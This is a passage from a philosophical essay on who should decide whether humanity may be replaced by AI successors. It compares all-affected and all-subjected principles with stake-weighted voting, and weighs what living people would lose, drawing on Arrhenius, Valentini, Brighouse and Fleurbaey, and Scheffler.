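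After reviewing the most credible accounts of being subject to a law, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle is best treated as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case. Being subject to a law would then be one way of being affected. The replacement of humanity supports their conclusion, since a company could bring it about without giving anyone an order, and is at least as plausible a cause as a parliament.

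### A national referendum or a worldwide one

Arrhenius uses an example about nuclear weapons to test the view that the right electorate is simply the population of the existing state. The United States government decides to resume atmospheric nuclear tests and expects the fallout to kill or injure several people. It can test over the Nevada desert, where the fallout will reach only Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind will carry it into Mexico. The government holds a referendum, and a large majority of Americans chooses the border. On that view, there is nothing undemocratic about this decision.

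His real-world example is Barsebäck, a nuclear power station on the south coast of Sweden. The Swedish parliament controlled where it was built, how it was maintained and when it closed. All of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of it, and Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident, but they could only lobby the Swedes, not vote.

A national referendum on replacement would be worse than either. The American voters at least had a Nevada option, which would have kept the harm among the people who chose it. No country can replace humanity only within its own borders, so the all-affected principle requires a worldwide vote, whether one applies it through Arrhenius's differences or Goodin's possibilities. The all-subjected principle requires one only if the law makes demands on everyone, or if somebody imposes the replacement by force everywhere. Otherwise a national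 electorate would satisfy it, which is a good reason to doubt that it is the right test for this decision.

Hultin Rosenberg (2020) takes an intermediate position in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, including everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. No state has a recognised authority to end humanity, but a state may well have authority to license a technology on its own territory. If replacement were a foreseeable consequence of that decision, people everywhere would belong to the demos of any state able to build the successors, and could vote in its elections as well as in a referendum on replacement. Robert Dahl heard a half-serious version of this from a friend in Latin America, who said that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. The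 suggestion troubled Dahl, but he warned readers against dismissing it as absurd.

Miller thinks the dispute is too narrow because it concerns only the constituency, the set of people who decide. The constituency has to fit with the domain, which is the area and population the decision applies to, and with the scope, which is the range of matters the constituency may decide. Ideally, a body of people decides about its own territory, on matters that are properly its own. When the three don't match, we can change any of them.

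In a national referendum on replacement, the constituency would be one country and the domain would be the whole Earth, which is an extreme mismatch. For American tests near the border, the government could shrink the domain by moving the tests to Nevada. The domain of replacement can't be shrunk, so the only remedies are to expand the constituency to the whole world or to take replacement off the national agenda. Supporters of a worldwide referendum tend to overlook how much simpler the second remedy would be.

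Miller also has reasons to be wary of a worldwide vote. He wants members of an electorate to have roughly equal influence, and he thinks this is achievable only over a series of decisions, in which people who lose one vote can expect to win others. In a single vote the minority gets nothing, and a vote on replacing humanity could hardly be part of a series. He also looks for solidarity, the mutual regard that leads people to accept results they dislike and to avoid imposing divisive ones, and there is less of it among the world's eight billion people than among the citizens of most countries. He allows that some international rules may be legitimate even though states negotiated them without direct democratic control. That may be true of rules on fishing quotas or air traffic, which a government can renegotiate if it regrets them, but it seems much less true of a treaty to replace humanity.

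Lagerspetz shows that if a worldwide vote proved impossible, the largest electorate that could be assembled, such as the citizens of all the democracies, would not necessarily be the next best choice. The obstacles that rule out the ideal electorate may also be reasons against the next largest one, and nobody has explained how to measure which imperfect electorate is closest to the ideal. A vote among three billion people may be no better than a national vote if the other five billion would have voted differently, and it would falsely appear authoritative.

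### Nozick's suitors

The best-known objection to the all-affected principle comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. In his example, four men propose marriage to a woman. Her decision will greatly affect all four, and perhaps others who hope to marry one of them. Nozick asks whether anyone would propose that all five should vote on whom she marries, and evidently nobody would.

Arrhenius agrees about the woman but denies that her case refutes the principle. He argues that a say can be a vote, a veto, or only a right to join the discussion or make proposals, and that the kind of say can vary with the kind of interest. The woman's interest in choosing her own husband is so basic that she should have a veto. The suitors may plead their case, and she may ignore them or tell them to stop. Warren reaches the same result by counting only essential interests, those in self-determination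 and self-development. A vote that imposed a husband on her would override these interests, which democracy exists to protect. Warren's published version of the argument, *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, keeps this restriction.

The reply saves the principle but makes it depend on a list of basic interests that the principle does not supply. The marriage example also applies to replacement. The peaceful route to replacement requires people to stop having children, and whether to have a child is as personal a choice as whom to marry. If the woman can veto her marriage, couples can presumably veto a vote that would forbid them to have children. A majority for replacement could then build the successors, but it could not complete the replacement while anyone still wanted a family. Nor could a majority against replacement require anyone to have children. The public would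 be left to decide whether anybody may create the successors and hand the world over to them.

Nozick's second example comes from a Dr. Seuss book in which the animals living in the antlers of Thidwick the moose vote that he may not cross a lake to better pasture. Nozick thought it absurd that Thidwick should be bound by this vote. Arrhenius disagrees. If the animals are conscious and competent, and the crossing is a matter of life and death for them while Thidwick would gain only better grass, he thinks they should have a vote and perhaps a veto. A person who would lose their life or home to the successors could make a similar claim against someone who merely finds the successors exciting. People who would live out their lives in comfort could not make this claim as easily, if at all, because peaceful replacement threatens nobody with an early death. The strength of their claim would depend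 largely on how bad it is for them to be among the last human beings.

### Valentini's break with the dispute

Valentini draws a more radical conclusion from the suitors example. Any decision raises the questions of who should make it, how they should make it, and what they should decide. The all-affected principle, she thinks, mostly helps with how to decide. The woman should be considerate of the men she turns down, and that is all they can ask. Who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice and on what is feasible. Marc chooses which charity gets his money because the money is his, while a lecturer sets the exam because that usually produces better exams.

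She makes similar objections to the all-subjected principle. If someone insists on entering her flat, she or the police may force them to stay out, and they have no right to a say in that decision. A teacher has authority over pupils who did not vote on the exam. The replacing state could try to use the flat example against foreigners who resisted it, but that would assume that the world already belonged to the state.

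Valentini's own test cases are two votes of 2016, the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election. As an Italian living in Britain, she could vote in neither. She thought the American result would probably affect her more, since she could leave Britain, as she later did, but nobody could escape the American president. Yet only her exclusion from the Brexit vote seemed unfair. Her degree of subjection does not explain the difference either, because both countries' laws bind her conditionally in the same way, forbidding her to steal if she is on their territory.

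She explains the difference partly by feasibility. Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, while letting the whole world vote for an American president would be completely unworkable. She also argues that she had moved to Britain on the understanding that her rights as a European citizen would last, and that a vote she could not take part in changed those terms. She admits that this is arguable, since every member state could always leave the Union.

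The point about changed terms applies well to replacement. People have had children, saved money and founded institutions on the understanding that there would be later generations, and nobody told them that a referendum might decide otherwise. Living people everywhere would therefore have a complaint even if the vote satisfied some formal test of membership. The understanding was never explicit, but it is harder to dismiss than the one about European citizenship, because the EU treaties allowed member states to leave, while no treaty provided for replacing humanity.

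Arrhenius's and Valentini's views are closer than they sound. He regards the all-affected principle as one ideal to be weighed against others, and she agrees that affected interests should count in almost every political decision. They disagree about what is lost if a worldwide vote is impossible. Arrhenius thinks leaving people out makes the decision less democratic, even when the exclusion is justified on balance. Valentini thinks there is no separate democratic value to lose, and that the best arrangement is the one that best serves the values that usually justify democracy, such as equality, security and respect for basic rights.

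Her appeal to feasibility also needs care. She reasons that if the United States could not have included her in its election, it did not wrong her by leaving her out. A company that wanted to build AI successors could likewise argue that, since it could not possibly consult eight billion people, it wronged none of them by going ahead. But the United States had to elect a president in 2016 and could not wait for a worldwide register of voters, whereas no deadline forces anyone to replace humanity.

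## Votes weighted by stakes

Arrhenius's difference test identifies who has a stake in a decision and how large it is, but an election that gives every member one vote ignores the size of the stakes. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a proportionality principle that takes both into account: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". They were thinking of elections, local government and firms, so applying the principle to replacement extends their argument.

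### No stake, no vote

Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by people's interests, which include human flourishing broadly and not only money. Their proportionality principle gives everyone with a stake some power over the decision and everyone else none. Democratic theorists usually decide first who belongs to the demos and then how its members should share power. The principle settles both questions together, because being outside the demos is the same as having a weight of zero.

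Equal votes are still right when stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in the main national elections. But they point out that every election so far has given one vote to each member of a restricted group and none to anyone else.

The Stockholm vote on congestion charges shows how much a result can depend on who is given no vote. Katharina Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, reports that about 53% of the valid votes in the city were in favour. Fourteen municipalities in the surrounding county held referendums on roughly the same question, and adding all the votes together gives a majority of about 52.5% against. Neither electorate would satisfy proportionality. A commuter who paid the charge every day would have more voting weight than a pensioner who drove in twice a year, and someone in the county who never went into the city and gained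 nothing from the revenue would have no vote.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey write that the principle covers any decision, whether it is about "scratching one's nose or pushing the nuclear button". It therefore applies to a company that decides to build AI successors as much as to a parliament that licenses them, whereas the all-subjected principle is hard to apply to the company. They accept that the freedom to leave can sometimes substitute for a say, as when shoppers switch to another store. But nobody could escape the replacement of humanity by moving elsewhere.

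They also derive human rights from the same idea. Nobody else has a stake in what a person thinks or whether someone beats her, so she alone should decide these things. This protection weakens once other people are affected, which could be a problem if humanity were being replaced. Every birth would postpone the day when no human beings remained, so people who wanted that day to come could claim a stake in whether their neighbours had children. Couples could reply that their own stake is far larger, but that would only give their votes more weight, without letting them veto the decision.

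### Respect, autonomy and outcomes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend the principle with arguments from equal respect, autonomy and the quality of the decisions it leads to.

People often defend equal votes as an expression of equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes, but they don't think unequal votes are always disrespectful. They argue that the usual argument from equal respect to equal votes works only if stakes are about equal. When stakes are very unequal, equal power subjects the people with the most to lose to "the will of the unconcerned or the less concerned".

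Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, illustrate the point with a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over whether to permit taller buildings. Suppose a tenth of residents are renters who risk losing their homes, and each would gain 100 units of benefit from the change. The rest own their homes, and each would lose one unit. The owners would win a referendum by nine to one, although the renters' total gain from the change would be more than ten times the owners' total loss.

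The argument from respect has a weakness that Brighouse and Fleurbaey notice in another context. They refuse to adjust adults' votes for small differences in moral competence, partly because a public mark of low standing would hurt people. A childless man of 85 who received one vote on humanity's future while his neighbour received three might feel much the same hurt, even if an official explained that the number measured his stake and not his worth.

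The argument from autonomy starts with decisions that concern only one person. She has more control over her life if she makes them herself. By extension, people have more control over their lives if they have more power over the decisions that matter more to them. Angell and Huseby, who base their own view on autonomy, give an example with three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one voter, who favours it, and very little to the other two, who mildly oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses on the matter they care about most. If votes are proportional to stakes, all three pass.

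The example works because the three voters have their largest stakes in different decisions. In a vote on replacement, supporters and opponents might both have their largest stake in the same decision, and no set of weights could give both sides control over it. Proportionality could still be the fairest way to divide control, but the losers would gain little autonomy from it.

### The weighted majority theorem

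The argument from outcomes rests on a theorem about the weighted majority rule, which is a majority vote in which each voter's vote counts in proportion to a weight, here the stake. Let I(x) stand for how well a person's interests fare under option x, and I(y) for how well they fare under option y. Let f be a concave function, meaning one whose curve rises more and more slowly, so that the same gain counts for less the better off a person already is. Each voter's weight in a choice between x and y is

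|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its sign. According to the theorem, if everyone votes in their own interests, the weighted majority rule ranks the options by the sum of f(I) over all voters. Philosophers call such a sum prioritarian because it gives priority to benefits for the worse off.

For the proof, suppose the options are replacement and continuation. Everyone who would do better under replacement votes for it, with a weight equal to what they would gain, measured in units of f. Everyone who would do better under continuation votes for it, with a weight equal to what they would lose under replacement. The votes for replacement therefore add up to the total gains, and the votes against add up to the total losses. Replacement wins if the gains are larger than the losses, which means that the sum of f(I) is higher under replacement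 than under continuation. Berndt Rasmussen notes that people with no stake can be left out, since they would add the same amount to the sum under either option.

With invented numbers, imagine 100 voters and let f leave interests as they are, which is the limiting case in which nobody gets priority:

| | Voters | Stake of each | Total by headcount | Total by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For replacement | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
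| Against replacement | 40 | 3 | 40 | 120 |

Replacement wins the headcount 60 to 40 but loses the weighted vote 60 to 120. If it went ahead anyway, supporters would gain 60 units of well-being in total and opponents would lose 120, a net loss of 60 units, which equals the margin in the weighted vote.

The other case shows what f does. Let f be the square root, and suppose that replacement would raise one person's interests from 100 to 121 and reduce another's from 16 to 4. The first person's vote weighs 11 − 10 = 1 and the second's weighs 4 − 2 = 2, so replacement loses. The sum of the square roots is 14 under continuation and 13 under replacement, so the vote chooses the option with the larger sum. Without the square root, the weights would have been 21 and 12, and replacement would have won.

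The rule can also prevent circular results. Suppose voters have a third option, coexistence, in which AI beings and people share the world. One third of the voters rank continuation first, coexistence second and replacement third. Another third rank coexistence first, replacement second and continuation third, and the rest rank replacement first, continuation second and coexistence third. With equal votes, continuation beats coexistence, coexistence beats replacement, and replacement beats continuation, each by two to one. Weighted votes avoid this because each option has a single total, and the totals can be ranked.

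Officials would have to measure stakes separately for each pair of options. Someone might have a lot at stake in the choice between continuation and replacement but almost nothing in the choice between replacement in fifty years and replacement in a hundred. A single average weight would give this person too little power over the first choice and too much over the second. Berndt Rasmussen also cautions that when a ballot has three or more options, the theorem requires people to vote honestly on every pair. Voters who trade votes or misstate their preferences can create ties and cycles that honest voting would not have produced.

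Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even officials who could measure stakes as precisely as the theorem requires would need a vote to find the best option. Stakes show how strong people's interests are, but officials need the votes to learn which option those interests favor. An official might know that a woman of 20 has more at stake in replacement than a man of 90 without knowing whether either would be better off with it.

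This is a good answer as long as the official estimates stakes from outward signs such as age. An official who calculated stakes by working out how well each person would fare under both options would already know which option was better for that person. The more thoroughly officials measured the stakes, the less the vote would add. Like Arrhenius's test, the formula does not clearly assign a stake to beings who would exist under only one option.

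### Feelings, expertise and trustees

Feeling strongly about a decision does not give someone a larger stake in it. A teenager who has never thought about a machine civilisation has far more at stake than a man with a month to live who is thrilled by the idea. If votes were weighted by strength of feeling, fanatics would get the most, and everyone would have a reason to work themselves up before an election. Still, Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that a person's interests depend partly on what that person finds important. An engineer who has spent thirty years trying to build AI successors may have a real interest in seeing them built, as well as a strong desire for it.

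Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that expertise does not justify extra votes either, because technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. Experts may have more influence than others if they persuade voters with good reasons, since the voters then act on their own judgment. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider influence gained through charisma, manipulation, threats or bribes illegitimate, and ideally it would count toward a person's share of power. Since nobody knows how to count it this way, they would prohibit or counteract such influence where possible and apply the principle to formal power such as votes and vetoes.

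Some individuals have a stake but cannot vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore rely on a more basic principle, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. People who are competent to represent themselves should do so, out of respect for their autonomy. Those who are only partly competent should have power in proportion to their competence, and a trustee should exercise the rest of their share. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to take correct account of the person's interests. Children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and future generations could all have trustees. Most prisoners should cast their own votes, because they still have stakes in what happens after their release.

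Lower competence should reduce a person's own vote only if there is a publicly defensible way to measure competence. Age is an acceptable test for children, since most of them mature at about the same rate and having to wait for the vote does not stigmatise anyone. Above the age threshold, all adults count as equally competent.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that parents have special insight into their children's long-term political interests, even though they know their immediate needs, so parents are not automatically the right trustees. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that the whole electorate could represent children on the main political issues, with each voter taking an equal share, and they think the case for representing future generations this way is even stronger.

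In a vote on replacement, this suggestion could defeat its own purpose. Suppose we add 50 children to the earlier example, each with a stake of 8 against replacement, and divide their 400 votes equally among the 100 adults. Each adult gets four more votes, so the 60 supporters now have five each, or 300 in all, and the 40 opponents have seven each, or 280. Replacement passes because most of the children's votes have gone to adults who support it, against the children's interests. If separate trustees had cast these votes in the children's interests, replacement would have failed by 60 to 520. A trustee should therefore cast the represented person's votes separately and in that person's interests, and for a decision like this it would be safer to appoint trustees who do nothing else.

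### Who measures the stakes

Somebody has to assign the weights, and *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) notes that stakes may have several dimensions that can't be compared, that they may be uncertain, and that people may misreport them to gain influence. Measuring stakes in money can miss dignity, rights or irreversible harm. The paper recommends publishing how the weights change under different plausible scales, whether the result changes with them, and whose exposure the calculation leaves out. If stakes can't be compared, reporting the interests of different groups separately may be more honest than forcing them into one number.

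Rough estimates may be good enough in many cases. Flanigan and colleagues measure the harm of a bad voting result as the ratio of total well-being under the best option to total well-being under the winner. They prove that if officials overstate some voters' stakes relative to others' by up to a given factor, the worst possible ratio grows by no more than that factor. In a vote with two options, an error of up to a factor of two would leave the winner with at least half the total well-being of the better option. The example with 60 supporters and 40 opponents has a similar margin for error, since replacement would still fail if each opponent's true stake were anything above 1.5, half the official figure. Officials could probably be that accurate about who uses a bus route, but it is much harder to be confident that they could be that accurate about people's stakes in the end of humanity.

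Choosing f is harder still, because data can't settle how much priority the worse off should have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to take f from the correct theory of social justice. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and that a democracy should let them settle the disagreement together, whereas under this proposal whoever chooses the weights settles it for them. The objection is especially strong for replacement because the choice of f can decide the winner, as the square-root example showed. A preliminary vote on f would restart Whelan's regress, because that vote would need weights too.

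Angell and Huseby also face this problem to some extent, because they make a judgment about priority that not everyone would accept. They say that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, and that the less autonomous often have stronger interests for that reason.

Another of their objections seems to be mistaken. They say that on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, two people who are equally well off have equal stakes, even if a decision affects one of them hugely and the other hardly at all. But the formula measures the difference the decision makes to each person. If two people both start at 100, and one would rise to 121 and the other to just over 102, their stakes under the square root are 1 and about 0.1.

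### Equal budgets or independent weights

Officials would not need to estimate stakes if voters could reveal them by how they voted. Flanigan and colleagues propose letting each voter choose how much weight their vote carries in each of several elections held together, as long as the squares of the weights add up to no more than 1. The more weight a voter has already put on one election, the more of this limit any further increase uses up. Someone with stakes of 3 and 4 in two elections would do best to choose weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which are in the same proportion as the stakes.

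But a voter with stakes of 30 and 40 would also choose 0.6 and 0.8. Equal budgets show how one person's stakes in different questions compare, but not how they compare with other people's, so they undercount people who have more at stake overall. Flanigan and colleagues suggest balancing the ballot. For example, a question about public transport, which matters most to people without cars, could be paired with one about where to repair potholes, which matters most to drivers. It is hard to imagine a question to pair with replacement that would give everyone else as much at stake as the people with most to lose.

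In *Double Voting* (2014), Goodin and Tanasoca defend equal budgets for a different reason. They hold that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting, and ask why dual citizens may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in the same election. They think giving more total votes to people with more interests would conflict with democratic equality. Someone with interests in both Australia and the United States should therefore get a fraction of a vote in each, with the fractions adding up to one. Angell and Huseby call this the equal quantum criterion.

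Angell and Huseby's own rule is independent proportionality, which sets a person's weight in each decision by how much that decision affects them, whatever votes they have elsewhere. They compare Albert, who votes in France, with Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and acquire the same interest in Australian visa rules. If everyone had the same total voting power, Albert would get less say than Brita in Australia because France is more powerful than Sweden, even though the rules affect them equally. Angell and Huseby think this treats votes as goods to share out equally for their own sake, when the purpose of votes is to give people some control over decisions that affect their lives. They also deny that votes are scarce in the relevant sense, because giving one person a say in a decision takes nothing away from someone the decision doesn't affect.

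The two rules can give different results for replacement. In the earlier example, 60 supporters each have a stake of 1 and 40 opponents each have a stake of 3. Suppose every voter also has a total stake of 3 in other decisions. If people divide one vote in proportion to their stakes, each supporter puts a quarter of a vote into replacement and each opponent puts in half a vote, so replacement fails by 15 to 20. If the opponents instead have a total stake of 9 in other decisions, each puts in only a quarter of a vote and replacement passes by 15 to 10, though everyone's stake in replacement is unchanged. Under independent proportionality, replacement fails by 60 to 120 in both cases.

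This counts heavily against using an equal quantum here. It would penalise opponents for caring about other things, most of which replacement would also affect. Voters could respond by putting their whole vote into replacement, especially if they expected few later decisions to save it for, but if everybody did that the result would be an ordinary headcount. An equal quantum does require much less information, because voters rather than officials judge how much each decision matters to them. Angell and Huseby concede that this might make it a reasonable compromise in practice, though not the ideal.

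### Whether the rich would gain power

Defenders of voting systems that favoured the rich also appealed to stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall that people without property once had no vote, partly on the ground that political decisions concerned only taxpayers. Shareholders still have votes in proportion to their shares. The owner of an AI company might make a similar argument, since no one else would have so much money at stake in the decision to build successors.

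Brighouse and Fleurbaey's answer is the opposite, because a concave f gives more weight to the same gain or loss if the person is poor. Concavity alone would not be enough. If a billionaire's interests rose from 10,000 to 12,100, the square-root stake would be 10, five times that of the person who fell from 16 to 4. It matters more that the scale measures flourishing, not money, since it is hard to believe that any billionaire flourishes more than 600 times as much as a poor person. Angell and Huseby similarly argue that a factory may bring its owner a large profit, but other people have interests in housing, recreation or the environment. They add that a small group that would lose a place central to its way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire who would lose a great deal of money.

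They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people, because they have more interests. For replacement this seems a minor worry if stakes are measures of flourishing, since losing a fortune matters much less than losing a future. It would be a serious worry if people had to pay for their votes. Flanigan and colleagues point out that a dollar is usually worth more to a poor person, who would therefore buy fewer votes even with the same stake. The richest people would then have the most influence over whether anyone had descendants.

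### Voters who ignore their interests

The theorem assumes that people vote in their own interest, but many don't. Some vote for what they think is best for everyone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard this as harmless, and Berndt Rasmussen proves that it is if these voters are right about the common good. In the 60 and 40 example, a supporter who voted for the common good would oppose replacement, which would only increase the majority against it.

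The result can change if some people don't vote for their own interests. If 11 of the 40 opponents were so impressed by the prospect of AI successors that they voted for replacement against their own interests, their 33 votes would make replacement pass by 93 to 87, even though total well-being among the voters would still fall by 60. A successionist could say that these 11 were voting for the common good, because the successors' well-being counts too. Whether that is right depends on whose well-being should be included in the total.

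Other voters make mistakes about their own interests. Angell and Huseby imagine a badly-off man who gets extra votes because he is badly off and uses them to elect a president whose policies make him worse off still. At the next election he gets even more votes and makes the same mistake. If people voted for replacement and carried it out, they could not repeat the mistake, but they could not learn from it either. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that public discussion would correct false beliefs about what each option would do. Discussion could help people see what a childless old age would be like, but even experts may not know what AI successors would do.

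Mistakes also matter more when votes are unequal, because a mistaken voter with three votes casts all three the wrong way. Berndt Rasmussen shows that Condorcet's result about large majorities still holds for weighted votes, as long as there are very many votes and they are not too closely correlated. If millions of people rely on the same few sources of information about AI, their votes might well be too closely correlated.

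Low turnout can distort a weighted vote too. If 21 of the 40 opponents stayed at home, the other 19 would have 57 votes, and replacement would pass by three. With equal votes, this problem is partly offset because people with little at stake often don't vote, which leaves more influence to those who do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that abstention sometimes produces the same result as proportionality, but they judge participation by whether it represents people's interests properly. By that test there would be a strong case for making voting on replacement compulsory, or at least for having trustees cast the votes of people who could not get to the polls.

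Votes could instead stay equal, with voters doing the weighting themselves. In *Proportionality in its place*, Tanasoca (2025) considers a procedure in which citizens make claims about what the decision should be, based partly on their own interests, and then act as adjudicators, weighting each person's claim in proportion to how much the decision affects that person. If all 100 voters in the example did this accurately, they would reject replacement unanimously, since the claims against it, worth 120, outweigh the claims for it, worth 60. No official would have to assign weights, and nobody would be demeaned by having a vote that counts for less. But the 60 supporters would have to estimate their opponents' losses fairly and then vote against their own interests. If fewer than ten did so, replacement would still pass.

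## What living people have at stake

To weight votes by stakes, officials need to know how well each voter would fare under continuation and under replacement. Living people would exist under both, so for them at least the comparison makes sense. It is less clear what they would lose. Suppose births end over a few years, AI systems take over the work as the population ages, and nobody kills anyone. Everyone who votes on this plan would still die at about the same age.

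Living people have a stake in the length and quality of their own lives, the chance to have children, projects that need later people, and any benefits that come with AI successors. The benefits count in favour of replacement, and the rest mostly count against it.

### Growing old after the last birth

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler discussed a similar world in *The Afterlife* (2012). He took it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no birth has been recorded for more than 25 years. People can still live a normal lifespan, but they know that nobody will come after them.

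How much this would worsen someone's own life depends on their age. If births stopped today, someone who is 60 now would turn 80 when the youngest people were 20, so there would still be young nurses and electricians. Someone who is 20 now would turn 80 when the youngest nurse was 60, and the last baby would turn 80 with nobody younger to help. Scheffler adds that the harm could also reach older generations, because young people who expected no care in old age might be less willing to support their elders.

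If AI replaced humanity, machines could care for the last generation, unlike in the novel. With good enough machines and medicine, that generation might even live longer and more comfortably than it otherwise would have. But the last few million people would all be old, and they could not force anyone to keep a promise of care. A voter of 20 would have to rely on that promise for much longer than a voter of 70.

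The loss of the chance to have children also falls mainly on the young. If couples could refuse to take part, replacement would not directly take this chance away from anyone, but it could make having children much less attractive. A child born after most people had stopped having children would have few classmates and perhaps nobody their own age to marry. Even a 25-year-old who does not want children has something at stake, because people often change their minds about children. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Angell and Huseby treat the options open to people who might later revise their plans as part of those people's autonomy.

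### Scheffler on projects that need later people

Scheffler uses the word "afterlife" for the continued existence of other people after one's own death. To show how much it matters, he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Few people would be indifferent to this just because they would not be there to see it. He concludes that people care about more than their own experiences.

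The asteroid would kill people's friends and children, which is enough to explain the horror. Nobody dies early in the infertile world, but Scheffler thinks people would still find it catastrophic, and that many of their activities would seem less worthwhile. Cancer research is his clearest example, since success may be decades away and most of the benefit would go to later patients. Writers would lose their future readers, and people who keep up a religion or a language would have nobody to pass it on to. He suggests, more tentatively, that even food, music and sex might lose some of their appeal. He calls the general claim the afterlife conjecture.

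He points out that everyone now alive will be dead in the not too distant future, yet world leaders hold no crisis meetings about this. In the infertile world, the living would die no sooner, and the only difference would be that nobody came after them. If that difference is what makes the prospect a catastrophe, then in some respects the existence of unknown future people matters more to the living than their own survival.

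Some things would keep their importance, such as relief from severe pain and probably friendship. Scheffler also does not think people need humanity to last forever. Hardly anyone is troubled that the universe will end in billions of years, and it seems to be enough that humanity survives for a long and indefinite time after they die.

The conjecture covers a world with no successors of any kind, so it does not automatically apply to replacement by AI. In a note, Scheffler asks whether the emergence of a new species of nonhuman persons would restore people's confidence. He thinks it might provide "some consolation", depending on what the new beings were like and how their history was related to ours. AI systems that had learned from human writing would be more closely connected to our history than aliens would. But Scheffler doubts that the new species would seem as good as the survival of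 our own. People who expect others they know, or groups they belong to, to outlive them can think of the future as "a party one had to leave early", and he doubts that nonhuman persons could let them see it that way.

People might take some consolation in AI successors continuing their projects, but how much would depend on the project. A mathematician might be content for them to extend her theorems. A cancer researcher would find it useless for them to finish her research, because there would be no human patients left to treat. For someone trying to keep Welsh alive, the consolation would depend on whether machines speaking Welsh to each other counted as keeping the language alive.

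Scheffler's case is weakest on evidence. He admits that guesses about how people would react to such scenarios are "of questionable reliability and in any case impossible to verify", and he relies largely on introspection and a novel. The Boston Review's review, *Death and the Afterlife*, refers to "our supposed reaction". Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that the two scenarios might leave value and meaning largely intact. One reason to think so is that people could switch to projects that produce results within their lifetimes. A student who had not yet chosen a career would then lose little, but a 50-year-old researcher might lose the point of 25 years' work.

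Scheffler's reply to a related objection applies here. The objection is that the despair in the novel comes from disappointed expectations, and that people who had always known they were the last generation would be no more troubled than people now are by their own mortality. He finds this hard to believe, and thinks it at least as plausible that they would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

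Scheffler's argument is also hard to turn into voting weights because he distinguishes losing confidence in an activity from the activity losing its value, and he accepts that people in the infertile world could be making a mistake. He doubts that the cancer researcher would be, but he is less certain about a historian who gives up a study of Bulgarian military history. If the study would be just as valuable without later readers, the historian's despair is a mistake, and a rule that weights votes by interests should count only the misery that the despair causes.

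### Lenman and Finneron-Burns on what is bad about extinction

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, asks whether it matters when humanity ends, given that it will end some day. He argues that the timing makes no difference from an impersonal point of view, one that favours no particular generation. But he thinks people have good "generation-centred" reasons to want humanity to end later. These reasons can be outweighed. For example, the desire for successors does not justify having children who will foreseeably suffer.

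A stakes rule would count these generation-centred reasons because they belong to the people who would be voting. Lenman's view therefore allows that living people have a stake in rejecting replacement even if it would not make the universe worse. But some generation has to be last, and it will have the same reasons to object, so postponing the end would pass the loss to other people without preventing it.

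A critic could object that every person dies eventually too, and nobody concludes that the date doesn't matter. Lenman could answer that an early death is bad for the person who dies, but humanity is not a person and so can't be harmed by ending early. That answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the loss to the last people would be about the same whenever it came. People who had chosen to be last and accepted their successors might lose less than people who wanted descendants and were outvoted.

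How much living voters have at stake depends heavily on when replacement would happen. If Scheffler is right that people need only a long and indefinite future for humanity, living people would lose little from a proposal to complete replacement in a thousand years. Under a stakes rule, they would have hardly any claim to decide it, and those with the most to lose would be people not yet conceived.

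Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause various psychological traumas. She assesses these reasons using contractualism, the theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject, on their own behalf, any principle that allowed it. She argues that contractualists can count only the pain or death of existing people and the psychological traumas as reasons.

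In a peaceful replacement nobody dies early or suffers physical pain, so on this account only the psychological traumas remain. The despair that Scheffler describes would then be the only wrong done to living people. A government could in principle remove that wrong by relieving the despair, perhaps with good counselling or a drug.

Scheffler has a thought experiment that makes this hard to accept. An all-powerful being offers to make things matter to people again, either by restoring humanity's future or by giving them a drug that makes them falsely believe in it. He thinks people would not regard these as equally good, though they should if trauma were the only loss. A contractualist can reply that people could reasonably reject being deceived. But the cancer researcher also seems able to complain that other people's decision made her life's work pointless, and this complaint involves neither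 trauma nor deception. She could give this reason on her own behalf, so contractualism may have room for a larger stake than Finneron-Burns's four reasons suggest.

### Whether gains earn a vote

Replacement could also benefit living people. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that on most plausible consequentialist views extinction is not necessarily bad, because large enough gains to the present generation could offset the loss of potential well-being. He adds that in some circumstances these views suggest hastening extinction even when the alternative is a long human future with high well-being.

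His argument needs benefits that only extinction can bring. If AI systems could cure dementia whether or not people went on having children, the cure would give nobody a stake in replacement. Benefits that depend on replacement are harder to find. People would save the cost of raising children, and those who admire AI successors would see them take over. A company or government could also create a benefit by offering luxury only to a generation that agreed to be the last. The voters' stakes would then depend on how much the company or government chose to withhold.

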